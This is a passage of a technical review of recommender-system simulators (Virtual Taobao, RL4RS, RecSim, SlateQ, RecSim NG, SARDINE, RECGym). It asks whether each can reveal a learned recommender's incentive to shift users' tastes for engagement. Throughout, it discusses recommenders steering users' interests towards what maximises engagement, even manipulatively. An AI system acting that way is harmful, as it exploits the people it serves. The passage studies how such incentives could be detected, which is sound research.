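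$$E\big[D(\hat x)\big]+\alpha\,\mathcal H(\hat V)-\beta\,KL(\hat V\,\|\,V)$$

The first term rewards the generator when the discriminator $D$ classifies the artificial customer $\hat x$ as real. The other two depend on the mix of customer types, written $\hat V$ for artificial customers and $V$ for real ones. The entropy $\mathcal H$ is higher when the generator produces a wider variety of types, and the divergence $KL$ measures how much the two mixes differ. For instance, if 70 percent of real customers were bargain hunters, a generator that produced only convincing bargain hunters could score well on the first term but would score poorly on the other two.

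The next task was to learn how customers respond to what they see. The simplest method is to train a model to copy the recorded responses. But those records reflect the engine in use at the time, and customers copied from them may behave unrealistically once a new engine shows them different pages. Shi and colleagues therefore trained an imitation of the engine together with the imitation customers. Their method, multi-agent adversarial imitation learning or MAIL, repeats four steps:

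1. GAN-SD supplies a customer with a request.
2. The imitation engine chooses an action and the imitation customer responds, until the visit ends.
3. A discriminator learns to tell these simulated visits from recorded ones.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the customer and the engine so that the discriminator mistakes more of their visits for real ones.

The customer's policy takes the engine's action as an input, so the two policies together map a customer and a page number to a response. The algorithm treats them as a single policy and can therefore adjust both at once. Once both are trained, Shi and colleagues keep the simulated customers and have a new engine learn to sell to them.

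A powerful learning algorithm can find and exploit errors in these artificial customers, so that its policy sells well in the simulator and badly on the real site. Shi and colleagues noticed that the simulator was more reliable for policies that resembled the old one. They couldn't measure the resemblance directly, because in practice the old policy is unavailable, but most recorded actions were vectors of small size. The Action Norm Constraint reduces the reward for larger ones:

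$$r'(s,a)=\frac{r(s,a)}{1+\rho\,\max\{\|a\|-\mu,\,0\}}$$

With the paper's settings of $\rho=1$ and $\mu=0.01$, a purchase after an action of size 0.51 earns 0.67 instead of 1. The constraint protects the company from a policy that works only in simulation. If simulated customers' tastes could change, the constraint would also discourage the policy from changing them through large actions, whether or not this would work on real people.

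### Why nothing persists in a Virtual Taobao customer

From the engine's point of view, the state $s$ consists of the customer's features and request. Shi and colleagues define the next state as

$$\mathcal T(s,a)=\begin{cases}s, & \text{if the customer turns the page}\\ s'\sim\mathcal P^c, & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\mathcal P^c$ is the distribution of customers that GAN-SD learned. The engine's action $a$ appears nowhere on the right-hand side. It influences whether the customer turns the page, but a customer who does so has exactly the same features and request as before. After a purchase or a departure, the engine faces a new customer drawn at random. The same happens if a customer sends another request, so nobody ever comes back with a memory of the last search.

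Memory of earlier pages within a visit is almost as limited. Shi and colleagues assume in principle that customers remember the last few pages, but the artificial customer's decision depends only on the customer's features and request, the engine's action and the page number. On page three, the decision doesn't take into account what the first two pages showed.

Virtual Taobao's simulated customers also don't change with the time of day, although real customers do. To reproduce how purchase rates vary over a day, Shi and colleagues divided a day's records into 12 parts and trained a separate simulator on each. Each simulator has its own unchanging population.

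*Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2020), a student project on hotel search, lists as one of Virtual Taobao's problems that the recommender's actions have no effect on what the customer does next. That is slightly too strong, since the recommender's action affects the customer's immediate response and therefore how long the visit lasts. The recommender can even gain by planning around this. If a customer has expensive tastes and is ready to buy, it may do better by keeping them browsing, because the next customer will probably be less promising. The recommender then influences which customers it serves, but it doesn't change their tastes.

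### RL4RS and the arrangement of a page

The Chinese game company NetEase released RL4RS because researchers in this area mostly relied on invented data or adapted film ratings. *RL4RS* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2021) provides records of item sales in one of the company's most popular games, covering 149,414 users and 283 items. It also includes a simulator fitted to those records and a set of learning algorithms to compare.

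Each page offers nine items in three rows of three, and a row unlocks only after the user has bought everything in the row before it. Users buy an average of 5.46 of the nine items. They can refresh the page up to three times a day, so the longest simulated session has four pages, or 36 items.

The simulated user is a neural network that predicts which items on a full page a user will buy. Among its inputs are 42 numbers that describe the user and 64 that summarise the user's past clicks. The recommender fills the page one item at a time, and the state after each choice is simply the old state with the new item attached:

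$$s_{t+1}=(s_t,a_t)$$

Wang and colleagues at NetEase say that everything else in the state, including the user's preferences, keeps its current value. They also don't model the decision to leave. When a real user left early, they filled the rest of the session with random pages with no purchases, so the model cannot distinguish leaving from a complete lack of interest.

RL4RS therefore carries over only a list of the items chosen so far from one step to the next. Planning is still worthwhile because whether a user buys an item depends on the items around it. Wang and colleagues cite the decoy effect, in which people are more likely to buy an item if similar but more expensive ones surround it. To check how much planning might matter, they trained a separate model on the logs and used it to score short sequences of items. Choosing the most likely item each time scored 0.62, where 1 is the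 average of the top-scoring sequences. On the MovieLens film ratings, the same short-sighted method scored 0.99. A planner that beats a short-sighted policy in RL4RS has probably found a better way to arrange the items on a page.

The network might also have learned some real changes in taste within a session, because its predictions depend on what the user has already seen. An experimenter couldn't separate those changes from decoy effects, since the numbers that describe the user's preferences never change. Either effect would end with the session.

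### The five conditions applied

The table checks the three simulators against the five conditions for revealing an incentive to change preferences.

| Condition | RecoGym | Virtual Taobao | RL4RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences can change | Yes, at random | No | No |
| What the recommender shows affects how they change | Only the amount of drift, through clicks | No | No |
| Some preferences yield more reward | Yes | Yes, but no customer moves from one to another | Yes, but no user moves from one to another |
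| The reward covers the time after a change | Only if the experimenter trains a planner | There is no change to cover | There is no change to cover |
| A yardstick other than engagement | The user's original vector | None beyond purchases | None beyond purchases |

RecoGym comes closest to meeting the conditions, but its users' tastes are nearly what Carroll and colleagues call uninfluenceable. Recommendations can still influence users in one way, but this gives the recommender no incentive to show anything other than the most clickable product. Virtual Taobao and RL4RS fail the first condition.

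These simplifications are sensible for the developers' own tasks. A person's taste in products is unlikely to change much between two pages of search results, and a model that allowed for such changes would be harder to fit. A search policy trained in Virtual Taobao also increased revenue on the live site. The simplifications would be a problem only if someone used these simulators to decide whether a policy was safe to run on the same people for a year.

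The three simulators would need different additions to support such a test. Virtual Taobao's records come from a period when the engine acted at random, so they have the variety needed to fit a model of taste change. But the simulator treats every request as coming from a new customer, so a researcher would have to link each customer's requests over weeks or months. RL4RS users made about six visits each on average, but the published records include a session identifier and no user identifier, so it would be difficult to follow one person from visit to visit.

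RecoGym would need only one more term in its update to let recommendations change users. The term would move the user's vector slightly towards that of the product shown. Its size would be hard to choose, because RecoGym's users are invented and provide no evidence of how far an advertisement shifts a real person's tastes.

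## How does RecSim model interests and satisfaction that recommendations can shift?

RecSim, which Google released in 2019, can include a term for how recommendations change users, which RecoGym lacks. Researchers write the transition model for each environment themselves, and can let recommendations affect a user's interests, satisfaction, both or neither. Ie and colleagues present three case studies. In the first, users never change and the recommender only has to learn what they like. In the second, consumption slowly raises or lowers users' satisfaction with the service. The third, built to test an algorithm called SlateQ, lets consumption shift users' interests, and the developers describe that shift as a success.

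### Fixed interests

In the simplest case, the recommender shows one item at a time and can't see the user's interests. Each item belongs to one topic and has a quality, meaning its appeal to users in general. The chance of a click depends on the user's interest in the topic plus the item's quality. Ie and colleagues compared the click rates of five recommenders in two settings. With "high topic affinity", interest influences the user's choice more than quality does, and with "low topic affinity", interest matters less.

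| Recommender | Click rate, low affinity | Click rate, high affinity |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.86% | 14.97% |
| Greedy, knows the average user | 9.59% | 17.56% |
| Q-learning with a table | 8.24% | 20.16% |
| Q-learning with a neural network | 9.64% | 23.28% |
| UCB1 | 9.76% | 25.17% |

The greedy recommender uses a model of how users choose and what they like on average, but it learns nothing about the individual user. UCB1 tracks each topic's click rate, adds a bonus that shrinks as it tries the topic more often, and shows the topic with the highest total. It samples many topics early on, then settles on those this user clicks. The two Q-learning programs learn by trial and error how many clicks to expect in the long run from each recommendation.

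UCB1 got 43 percent more clicks than the greedy recommender when affinity was high, but only 2 percent more when affinity was low and there was less to learn. Users' interests are static, so none of this gain came from changing them.

### Chocolate and kale

Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, built an environment in which satisfaction changes but tastes don't. It has two kinds of item. "Chocolate" is immediately appealing but makes users less engaged over time, while "kale" appeals less and makes them more engaged. A running score $p$ records the balance of past recommendations, and satisfaction $s$ depends on it:

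$$p_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\beta p_t+1 & \text{after kale}\\ \beta p_t-1 & \text{after chocolate}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau p}}$$

The factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, makes old recommendations count for less, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the score affects satisfaction. Engagement with an item is random, averaging $s$ times a constant for that kind of item. In their main experiment, Mladenov and colleagues set $\beta=0.9$, $\tau=0.25$, and the constants to 8 for chocolate and 2 for kale.

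A user with a score of 0 has a satisfaction of 0.5, so chocolate brings an average engagement of 4 and kale brings 1. Chocolate then lowers satisfaction to 0.44, and kale raises it to 0.56. If the next item is chocolate, it yields 3.5 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. Repeating simple patterns of recommendations until satisfaction settles gives these averages:

| Pattern | Satisfaction | Average engagement per item |
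|---|---|---|
| Chocolate only | 0.08 | 0.61 |
| Kale only | 0.92 | 1.85 |
| Kale and chocolate in turn | 0.47 to 0.53 | 2.60 |
| Two kale, then one chocolate | 0.66 to 0.73 | 2.86 |

A myopic policy always shows chocolate, because chocolate gets more immediate engagement than kale at any given level of satisfaction, but this policy has the lowest overall engagement in the table. Showing only kale triples that engagement, and a mixture does better still. Mladenov and colleagues found that the best policy shows kale when satisfaction is low, to raise it, and switches to chocolate once satisfaction is high enough, giving up some of it for more engagement.

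Chocolate always brings four times as much engagement as kale, whatever the user has seen. A long run of chocolate makes the user less responsive to everything, but it can't strengthen their preference for chocolate over kale. The environment therefore fails the first condition for revealing an incentive to change preferences, even though recommendations have a large effect on the user. Mladenov and colleagues mention "manipulative" content as an example of what brings short-term engagement but does long-term harm. As with the clickbait discussed earlier, a planner has an incentive to show less of it than a myopic policy does.

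### Why slow effects are hard to learn

Learning to recommend kale is harder than the table suggests. Mladenov and colleagues report that a policy's influence on users of a real platform can play out over 10,000 to 100,000 steps. Any single recommendation has little effect on total reward, and its long-run effect is often much smaller than the difference in immediate reward. Satisfaction is also latent, so the recommender can only estimate it.

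Mladenov and colleagues describe the difficulty in terms of the advantage, the amount by which the long-run value of the best action exceeds that of the second best. If each estimated value can be wrong by up to $\delta$, the learner may pick the worse action when the advantage is below $2\delta$. In the chocolate and kale environment, the advantage is small at every level of satisfaction because the immediate loss from kale largely offsets its later benefit. When they added noise to the satisfaction the learner observed, its estimated values for chocolate and kale became practically indistinguishable except at the highest levels of satisfaction.

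Their remedy is to make the learner commit to an action for several steps, which they call temporal aggregation. A choice between one kale item and one chocolate item becomes a choice between five of each. The consequences of choosing badly add up over the five steps, while the error in estimating the user's satisfaction need not grow with them. In an environment that changes very slowly, repeating an action $k$ times multiplies the advantage by about

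$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}$$

which is 4.9 for five repetitions and a discount factor of 0.99. The cost is that the recommender reacts late when the best action changes. If the long-run value of an action can change by at most $L$ per step, the total loss is at most $2kL/(1-\gamma)$, so it is small when users change slowly.

To test this, Mladenov and colleagues trained ten policies for each setting, each on 30,000 simulated recommendations. Committing to each action for three or five steps nearly doubled performance at best. Ie and colleagues report that this commitment brought the policies close to what they achieved when satisfaction was fully visible. A gentler method, which penalizes the learner for switching actions, helped less, and too high a penalty made the policy worse than no penalty. Mladenov and colleagues suspect that repeating actions also helps the learner collect more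 informative data as it explores.

The same reasoning applies to slow changes in taste. If a simulated recommender doesn't change users' tastes, the experimenter should repeat the test with some form of aggregation before concluding that changing them wouldn't increase the recommender's reward.

### How interests move in the SlateQ environment

The SlateQ environment lets recommendations change users' tastes. Ie and colleagues draw each user's starting interests in 20 topics uniformly between −1 and 1. Six high-quality topics have average item qualities spread evenly between 0 and 3, and the other fourteen have averages between −3 and 0. Users discover an item's quality only after choosing it, so they choose by interest. Each session has 200 units of time, and better items use less of it: an item of quality 3 uses 0.8 units, one of quality 0 uses 4, and one of quality −3 uses 7.2. A session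 would have time for more than 240 items of quality 3 but only about 28 of quality −3.

After a user consumes an item, their interest $I$ in its topic moves up or down by a step $\Delta$. The published formula is

$$\Delta(I)=(-y\,|I|+y)\cdot(-I),\qquad y=0.3$$

The new interest is $I+\Delta$ with probability $(I+1)/2$ and $I-\Delta$ otherwise. Taken literally, the formula gives a $\Delta$ of −0.075 for an interest of 0.5, so the interest falls to 0.425 with a probability of 75 percent. Under this reading, consuming an item lowers the user's interest in its topic on average, whether that interest was positive or negative. But Ie and colleagues write that positive interests are more likely to become more positive and negative ones more negative. The rule does this if $\Delta$ is taken as the size of the step, $y|I|(1-|I|)$. An interest of 0.5 then rises to 0.575 with a probability of 75 percent.

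| Interest before | Size of step | Chance that it rises | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.027 | 5% | −0.024 |
| −0.5 | 0.075 | 25% | −0.038 |
| −0.1 | 0.027 | 45% | −0.003 |
| 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.027 | 55% | +0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 75% | +0.038 |
| 0.9 | 0.027 | 95% | +0.024 |
| 1 | 0 | | 0 |

Under this rule, a recommender has the most influence over people with moderate likes or dislikes. It has no influence over people at either extreme, which seems reasonable, or over people with an interest of exactly 0, which seems less reasonable. An interest can't change sign, because no step is larger than 30 percent of the interest itself. Half of all starting interests are negative, and no sequence of recommendations can make them positive. Each item the user consumes on a disliked topic deepens the dislike on average. The recommender can strengthen existing tastes but can't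 create new ones, so this rule could not represent the neutral user in the earlier worked example, who is converted by extreme items.

Ie and colleagues' description suggests another rule. They describe $y$ as the fraction of the distance to the maximum that an interest moves, and say that neutral interests change more than entrenched ones. A step of $y(1-|I|)$ would fit both statements. It would move an interest of 0 by 0.3 in either direction with equal probability, and an interest of 0.5 by 0.15. A mild dislike could then become a liking in a single step if it was within about 0.23 of zero. An experimenter who wants to study this kind of conversion needs to know which rule the program runs, because only one allows it.

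Under any of these rules, only consumption changes tastes. SlateQ assumes that neither the reward nor the user's next state depends on the items the user passed over. A simulated user's interests therefore stay the same no matter how often they scroll past an alarming headline. Ie and colleagues acknowledge that thumbnails and descriptions might arouse curiosity without a click, but they consider this effect small enough to ignore in many applications.

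### How SlateQ gives credit for changing a user

With 20 topics and slates of three, there are 1,140 possible combinations of different topics, too many for a learner to try each one often enough. SlateQ learns the long-run value of single items instead, and combines them:

$$Q(s,A)=\sum_{i\in A}P(i\mid s,A)\,\bar Q(s,i),\qquad \bar Q(s,i)=R(s,i)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,i)\,V(s')$$

In SlateQ, the value $Q$ of showing slate $A$ to a user in state $s$ is the average of the values $\bar Q$ of its items, weighted by the probability that the user picks each one. An item's value consists of the immediate reward $R$ and the value $V$ of the user's next state $s'$, which includes their interests. If watching a chess lesson makes a user keener on chess, and keen chess viewers stay longer, SlateQ adds the later gain to the value of the lesson. It counts this gain the same way as a gain from saving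 the user's time.

The best slate may leave out the item the user is most likely to pick. In an example from Ie and colleagues, item $a$ has a choice weight of 2 and a long-run value of 0.8, while $b_1$ and $b_2$ each have a weight of 1 and a value of 1. Choosing nothing has a weight of 1 and a value of 0. The slate $\{a,b_1\}$ is worth $(2\times0.8+1\times1)/4=0.65$, and $\{b_1,b_2\}$ is worth $(1+1)/3=0.67$. The second slate is worth more despite a lower chance of a click, 67 percent instead of 75, because $a$ would draw clicks away from an item with a higher long-run value.

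Ie and colleagues evaluated the trained recommenders on 5,000 simulated users. The return is the total engagement in a session.

| Recommender | Average return | Average quality of items consumed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 159.2 | −0.59 |
| Myopic | 166.3 | −0.54 |
| SlateQ, one round of policy improvement | 168.4 | −0.49 |
| SlateQ, full Q-learning with the best slates | 174.6 | −0.31 |

The best planner produced about 5 percent more engagement than the myopic recommender. When Ie and colleagues had the simulated users choose by a cascade rule instead of the rule SlateQ assumed, the best planner still beat the myopic recommender by about 2 percent. This tested whether planning still helps when the choice model is wrong, but not when the rule for how interests change is wrong.

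### A change of taste counted as success

Ie and colleagues write that users in this experiment may begin with an interest in low-quality topics, but that "their interests shift to higher quality topics" if the recommender learns which topics have greater long-term value. This is induced preference change, and the reward encourages it. In the SlateQ paper, they say explicitly that they let the recommender see every user's interests exactly in order to focus on how it learns to influence them. They also describe the trade-off it faces between nudging users towards better topics and using up their time in the short run.

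The environment meets the first four of the five conditions: interests can change, consumption affects how they change, interests in high-quality topics yield more engagement, and the learner weights every part of the session equally. None of the simulators in the previous section meets all four. The experiment lacks the fifth, a yardstick. Its results include the engagement and the quality of the items consumed, but not the users' interests at the end.

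Without those, it isn't clear how much the interests shifted. Even if users' interests never moved, a planner would have a good reason to recommend high-quality items, because they use less time. The influence on interests looks weak by comparison. Suppose a slate contains one item on a topic in which the user's interest is 0.5, while the other two items and the option of choosing nothing all have a utility of 0. Under the logit rule, raising that interest to 0.575 increases the chance that the user picks the item from 35 to 37 percent. The average quality of what users consumed also stayed below zero under every recommender. It would have been about 1.5 if users had consumed only items from the six good topics and divided their attention evenly among them. Much of the planner's gain may therefore have come from better selection of items.

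One could find out by applying Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, because setting $y$ to zero produces the copy of the environment that the test requires. Recording users' final interests under each recommender in the table would also show how much further the planner shifts those interests than the other recommenders do.

Even if the simulator recorded how users' interests change, those records would not be enough to judge whether the change is good. In this environment "quality" is a single number that makes a session last longer, and Ie and colleagues define satisfaction in the experiment as quality alone. A user's interests don't affect it, so someone who dislikes opera is as satisfied with an excellent opera broadcast as an enthusiast would be. The developers evidently have good content in mind, and many people would welcome a recommender that led them to it. But if the six topics were gambling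 streams that viewers find hard to turn off, the equations and the learned policy would be the same.

To distinguish the two cases, the environment would need separate variables for how long an item keeps people engaged and how much it benefits them, and at least some topics would have to score high on one and low on the other. It would also need a second score that doesn't reward session length, such as the value of the consumed items judged by the user's starting interests.

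Ie and colleagues also tested a version of SlateQ live on YouTube, giving its recommendations to a small fraction of users for three weeks. Those users' sessions had more engagement time than those of a control group. The researchers again published only engagement measures, which can't show whether users' interests changed.

RecSim's developers never offered it as a way to audit recommenders. Ie and colleagues advise against using the bundled environments even as benchmarks, except for research on the specific phenomena those environments represent. Each session begins with a newly sampled user, so in the SlateQ environment changes in a user's tastes don't last beyond the session, and one user's experience doesn't affect another's.

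Researchers can change all of this because the platform leaves the user model open. Ie and colleagues' code has not been updated in more than four years, but 188 other repositories depend on it. Google has moved on to a successor, RecSim NG. *Flexible, Scalable, Differentiable Simulation of Recommender Systems with RecSim NG* (Mladenov and Hsu, 2021) presents it as a response to the gap between simulation and real applications.

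## What do RecSim NG, SARDINE and RECGym add to the modelling of changing users?

RecSim NG, SARDINE and RECGym can all let recommendations change a simulated user's tastes, as RecSim can. RecSim NG, which Google released in 2021, can also estimate hidden tastes from records of behaviour. SARDINE, from Naver Labs Europe and two universities, has separate controls for boredom and taste change. RECGym updates tastes by a rule so simple that one can calculate its long-run result exactly. None of the three reports how far a recommender has moved its users' tastes unless the experimenter adds that measurement.

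### How RecSim NG builds a simulation

RecSim NG divides a simulation into entities, behaviours and stories. An entity holds the parameters of a whole population, such as all the users or all the content providers. Its behaviours are the rules its members follow. A user entity typically has one behaviour that draws the starting state, one that produces a response to a slate of recommendations, and one that updates the state. A story is the code that creates the entities and connects them, so that the recommender's slate feeds into the users' response, which feeds into their next state. The story can take the user model as an argument, so an experimenter can run the same recommender on different kinds of user.

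For each state variable, the experimenter chooses one of three kinds of model. A static model draws a value at the start and keeps it. A dynamic model changes the value at each step, and recommendations can influence the change. A belief model estimates a hidden value from past observations, as when a recommender keeps updating its estimate of a user's interests.

In the RecSim NG paper, Mladenov and colleagues give an example of a user with dynamic interests. The interests $S$ and each item's features $F$ are vectors of the same length, and each item has a quality $q$ between −1 and 1. After the user consumes an item,

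$$S_t=S_{t-1}+\lambda\,q\,(F-S_{t-1})+\xi$$

where $\lambda$ sets how sensitive the user is and $\xi$ is random noise. Take a single dimension, an interest of 0.2, an item at 1.0 with a quality of 0.5, and $\lambda=0.1$. The interest moves by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04, to 0.24 before noise. If the quality were −0.5, the interest would move away from the item, to 0.16.

Here the direction of change depends on the item's quality, whereas in RecSim's SlateQ environment it depended on whether the user already liked the topic. This means a recommender can lead a user to a topic they had no interest in. Distant items move the user further if picked, but the probability of picking an item is proportional to $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is its distance from the user's interests. If the only other item on the slate matches the user exactly, the expected movement is proportional to $d/(1+e^{d})$, which is largest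 at a distance of about 1.3 and only an eighth as large at a distance of 5. The fastest way to move a user to a distant topic is therefore through a series of intermediate items, each a moderate distance from their current interests.

### Training a recommender on hidden, changing interests

In their first use case, Mladenov and colleagues train a recommender on users much like these. Each user has a hidden interest vector of 20 numbers. The recommender shows slates of two items to 1,000 users at a time for 100 steps, and keeps a record of the last 15 items each user consumed. Users engage more with better items, and some topics have better items than others.

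The recommender learns by REINFORCE, a method that makes choices from sessions with high total engagement more likely in future. A recommendation that lowers engagement at first can therefore still raise the session's total by moving the user towards a more rewarding topic. Mladenov and colleagues expect a recommender seeking long-run engagement to favour high-quality topics and gradually nudge users' interests towards them, losing some engagement in the short term when the items are far from what the user currently likes.

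Average engagement rose during training, but engagement is the only outcome Mladenov and colleagues report. As in the SlateQ experiment, the gain could have come from influencing users, learning what they liked, or picking better items. The researchers suggest varying how fast interests change, from not at all to very rapidly, to see how much history the recommender needs. The version with static interests would also serve as the control for Kasirzadeh and Evans's test.

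### Fitting hidden tastes to records

The value of $\lambda$ determines how much influence the recommender has. Researchers can't observe real people's interests directly, so they would have to estimate $\lambda$ from records of what people chose. A simulator that only generates new sessions is of limited help, because a generated session will almost never match a real one. With three equally likely responses at each step, only one in 59,049 ten-step sessions would match a given record.

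RecSim NG can instead calculate how probable a given session is. If $z_t$ is the user's interests after step $t$, $A_t$ the slate and $c_t$ the choice, the probability of a history of interests and choices is

$$p(z_{0:T},c_{1:T}\mid A_{1:T};\lambda)=p(z_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(c_t\mid A_t,z_{t-1})\;p(z_t\mid z_{t-1},c_t;\lambda)$$

The program can also calculate how this probability responds to a small change in $\lambda$, which shows in which direction to adjust the estimate.

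For example, suppose a user with an interest of 0.2 chooses ten times between an item at 1.0, with a quality of 0.5, and an item at −0.6, and picks the item at 1.0 every time. Both items start at a distance of 0.8. If $\lambda=0$, each choice is a coin toss, and the probability of these ten choices is 0.1 percent. If $\lambda=0.1$, each choice makes the next one more likely, and without noise the probability is 0.4 percent. The choices are therefore four times as likely with influence as without it. But the user's starting interest is also unknown. A user whose interest was 0.6 all along would make the same choices with a probability of 2.4 percent, without any influence. Evidence of influence has to come from how choices change over time and across different sequences of recommendations.

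Monte Carlo expectation-maximisation handles the unknown interests by repeating two steps. It draws plausible histories of the hidden variables, given the choices and the current parameters, then adjusts the parameters to make those histories and choices more probable.

Mladenov and colleagues tested this method in their second use case on sessions from a simulator whose true parameters they knew. The users had fixed interests but changing satisfaction. Satisfaction tended to rise when the best item on a slate suited the user better than the best item on the previous slate, and to fall when it suited them worse. The size of the change depended on each user's sensitivity. The fitting program was given data on satisfaction but not on interests or sensitivity, and it recovered the true parameters.

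This shows that the method works when the model has the right structure, which nobody can guarantee for a model of real people. It also doesn't test how recommendations influence tastes, because the users' interests never changed. Mladenov and colleagues outline the same procedure for users with changing interests. Mladenov and Hsu describe it as running the simulator "in reverse", and propose using the inferred preferences and satisfaction to assess the quality of users' experience. These estimates could provide a measure other than engagement if the model kept satisfaction separate from readiness to click, but in this use case higher satisfaction directly makes the user more likely to choose something.

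### When the catalogue changes instead of the user

In the third use case, users' interests are fixed and visible to the recommender, but content providers respond to its behaviour. Providers whose items recently attracted more users produce more items in the next period. The simulation has 2,000 users and 80 providers, and runs for 300 periods with 400 new items in each.

A myopic recommender always shows each user the closest matches. Providers that do well early on, perhaps by luck, then produce more, while the others produce less. This leaves users with less common tastes with poorer matches. Mladenov and colleagues compared this policy with one that raises the scores of items from neglected providers, up to a cap. With a cap of 1.2, mean cumulative utility per user was 161.34, versus 130.77 under the myopic policy. Higher caps gave worse results because the recommendations strayed too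 far from users' interests.

Under the myopic policy, users' consumption can narrow even when their tastes stay the same, so narrower consumption alone is not evidence that the recommender changed their preferences. As successful providers add content, some tastes also become easier to serve than others. If users' interests could change too, a recommender might gain by shifting users towards the best-supplied tastes. An experimenter could model this in RecSim NG, but none of the three use cases combines changing interests with responsive providers.

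### Separate controls for boredom and influence in SARDINE

Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2024) designed SARDINE to let researchers adjust each effect in a simulation separately. They had found RecSim hard to install, and its settings hard to interpret because several parameters often controlled the same effect. They say they did not intend to build a realistic simulator of the human mind.

SARDINE represents each user as a vector with positive weights on three to five of ten topics, and each of 1,000 items as a vector covering two or three topics. An item's relevance to a user is the dot product of their vectors. In the standard setting, the click probability for an item at the top of the slate rises from 0.7 percent at a relevance of 0.60 to 50 percent at 0.65 and 99.3 percent at 0.70. Each position further down the slate reduces the click probability by 15 percent.

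To represent influence, the program replaces the user's vector $e_u$ after each slate with a weighted average of that vector and the mean vector of the clicked items:

$$e_u\leftarrow\omega\,e_u+(1-\omega)\,\bar e_{\text{clicked}}$$

Setting $\omega=1$ turns influence off, and the ready-made environments that include influence use 0.95. If a user clicks a single item with a relevance of 0.64, the item's relevance rises to 0.95 × 0.64 + 0.05 = 0.658, and the probability of a click next time rises from 27 to 69 percent. Users can also acquire new interests. Someone with no interest in chess who clicks an item mostly about cooking but partly about chess gains a small positive weight on chess.

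With slates of ten, influence can also reduce clicks. The formula does not restore the vector's length after averaging, so clicks on dissimilar items shorten it. A user who kept clicking the same ten items, each with a similarity of 0.6 to the others, would drift towards an average whose relevance to each item is 0.64, just below the halfway point of the click curve.

A user becomes bored when too many of their recent clicks share a main topic. The program checks up to ten items that the user clicked in the last five steps. The published threshold is "more than" five, but five must be enough, because users who see one item at a time get bored in the experiments and cannot click more than five items in five steps. In one version, the bored user loses interest in that topic for five steps. In the other, which all the reported experiments use, the user leaves the platform for five steps. Both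 versions then restore the user's earlier tastes, so an experimenter can distinguish boredom from a lasting change of taste.

SARDINE also has settings for the randomness of clicks, the size of the slate, and whether the recommender sees the user's vector or only the clicks. Its nine ready-made environments combine these settings differently. Two of them are identical except that clicks influence tastes in SlateTopK-BoredInf but not in SlateTopK-Bored, which makes SlateTopK-Bored a frozen-preference control. Both are included in the installable package, *sardine-rec*.

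### What the SARDINE experiments found

The myopic benchmark in these experiments is a "greedy oracle", which has access to the user's current vector and always shows the most relevant items. When users saw one item at a time and could get bored and be influenced, it received about 50 clicks in 100 steps, because it repeatedly got five clicks and then lost the user for five steps. SAC (soft actor-critic), a reinforcement learning algorithm, received close to 70 clicks by varying the topics.

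With slates of ten, a version of SAC beat the greedy oracle by a good margin even when influence was off. Since it could not have gained by changing users' tastes, its advantage must have come from avoiding boredom. When Deffayet and colleagues lowered $\omega$ in steps from 1 to 0.85, clicks became harder to get for all four learning programs, and none of them beat the greedy oracle at 0.90 or below.

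The results therefore don't indicate that the programs learned to exploit their influence, but they don't show that there was nothing to exploit. Deffayet and colleagues trained the programs with a discount factor of 0.8, so a click 20 steps ahead counts for about 1 percent of its value. With this discount factor, a program can still learn to avoid a five-step absence. But moving a user halfway towards a new item takes about 14 clicks at $\omega=0.95$, so most of the later gain would carry little weight in training. The published outcomes are clicks and the number of steps spent bored, not how far users' vectors moved.

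Boredom also made it harder to learn about users from logs. Deffayet and colleagues fitted a standard click model to records from a policy that put the least relevant items first, then used the model to reorder the items. This closed 98 percent of the gap in clicks between the logging policy and the greedy oracle when users never got bored, but 89 percent when they did. The click model was given data on the users' boredom, which would be hidden on a real platform.

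### RECGym's self-reinforcing tastes

RECGym is a small environment in *SCOPE-RL* (Kiyohara, Kawakami and colleagues, 2023), a software library for training policies on logged data and estimating their value before deployment. SCOPE-RL can estimate the full range of outcomes under a policy, including the average of the worst sessions, as well as the overall mean. This would help an experimenter find harm concentrated in a few users, but only if the reward measured that harm.

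The user in RECGym is a vector $s$ of length 1, and each item has a feature vector $x$. The reward is the match $s\cdot x$ plus optional noise. According to SCOPE-RL's *RECGym*, the page that documents the environment, the user then changes by the rule

$$s\leftarrow\frac{s+\alpha\,(s\cdot x)\,x}{\lVert s+\alpha\,(s\cdot x)\,x\rVert}$$

with $\alpha=1$ in the example code. An item the user likes draws them closer, and an item they dislike drives them away. The user doesn't have to click, because every recommendation counts as consumed.

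Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, analysed a rule of the same form, which represents "biased assimilation", the tendency of people to move towards content they agree with and away from content they don't. They prove that if a recommender keeps showing one item of length 1, the match $m_t$ after $t$ recommendations satisfies

$$\frac{1}{m_t^2}-1=\frac{1}{(1+\alpha)^{2t}}\left(\frac{1}{m_0^2}-1\right)$$

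With $\alpha=1$, the right-hand side shrinks by a factor of four each time. A user who starts out only mildly interested in an item, with a match of 0.2, changes as follows:

| Times shown | Match with the item | Match with the user's original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.35 |

Over RECGym's default session of ten steps, the total reward is 8.0, compared with 2.0 if the user's tastes stay the same.

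Dean and Morgenstern conclude that maximising reward is almost trivial under this rule, because the recommender can repeat nearly any item that the user likes a little. A planner therefore has little advantage over a myopic recommender that always shows the closest match, and both change the user's tastes. A copy of the environment with frozen tastes would reward the same choice of item, so Kasirzadeh and Evans's test could miss the incentive here too.

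Dean and Morgenstern propose a second objective, which measures how closely the user's current tastes match their original ones (last column of the table). If the catalogue is varied enough and the recommender knows the original tastes, it can choose a mixture of items whose effects roughly cancel out, leaving the user's tastes almost unchanged.

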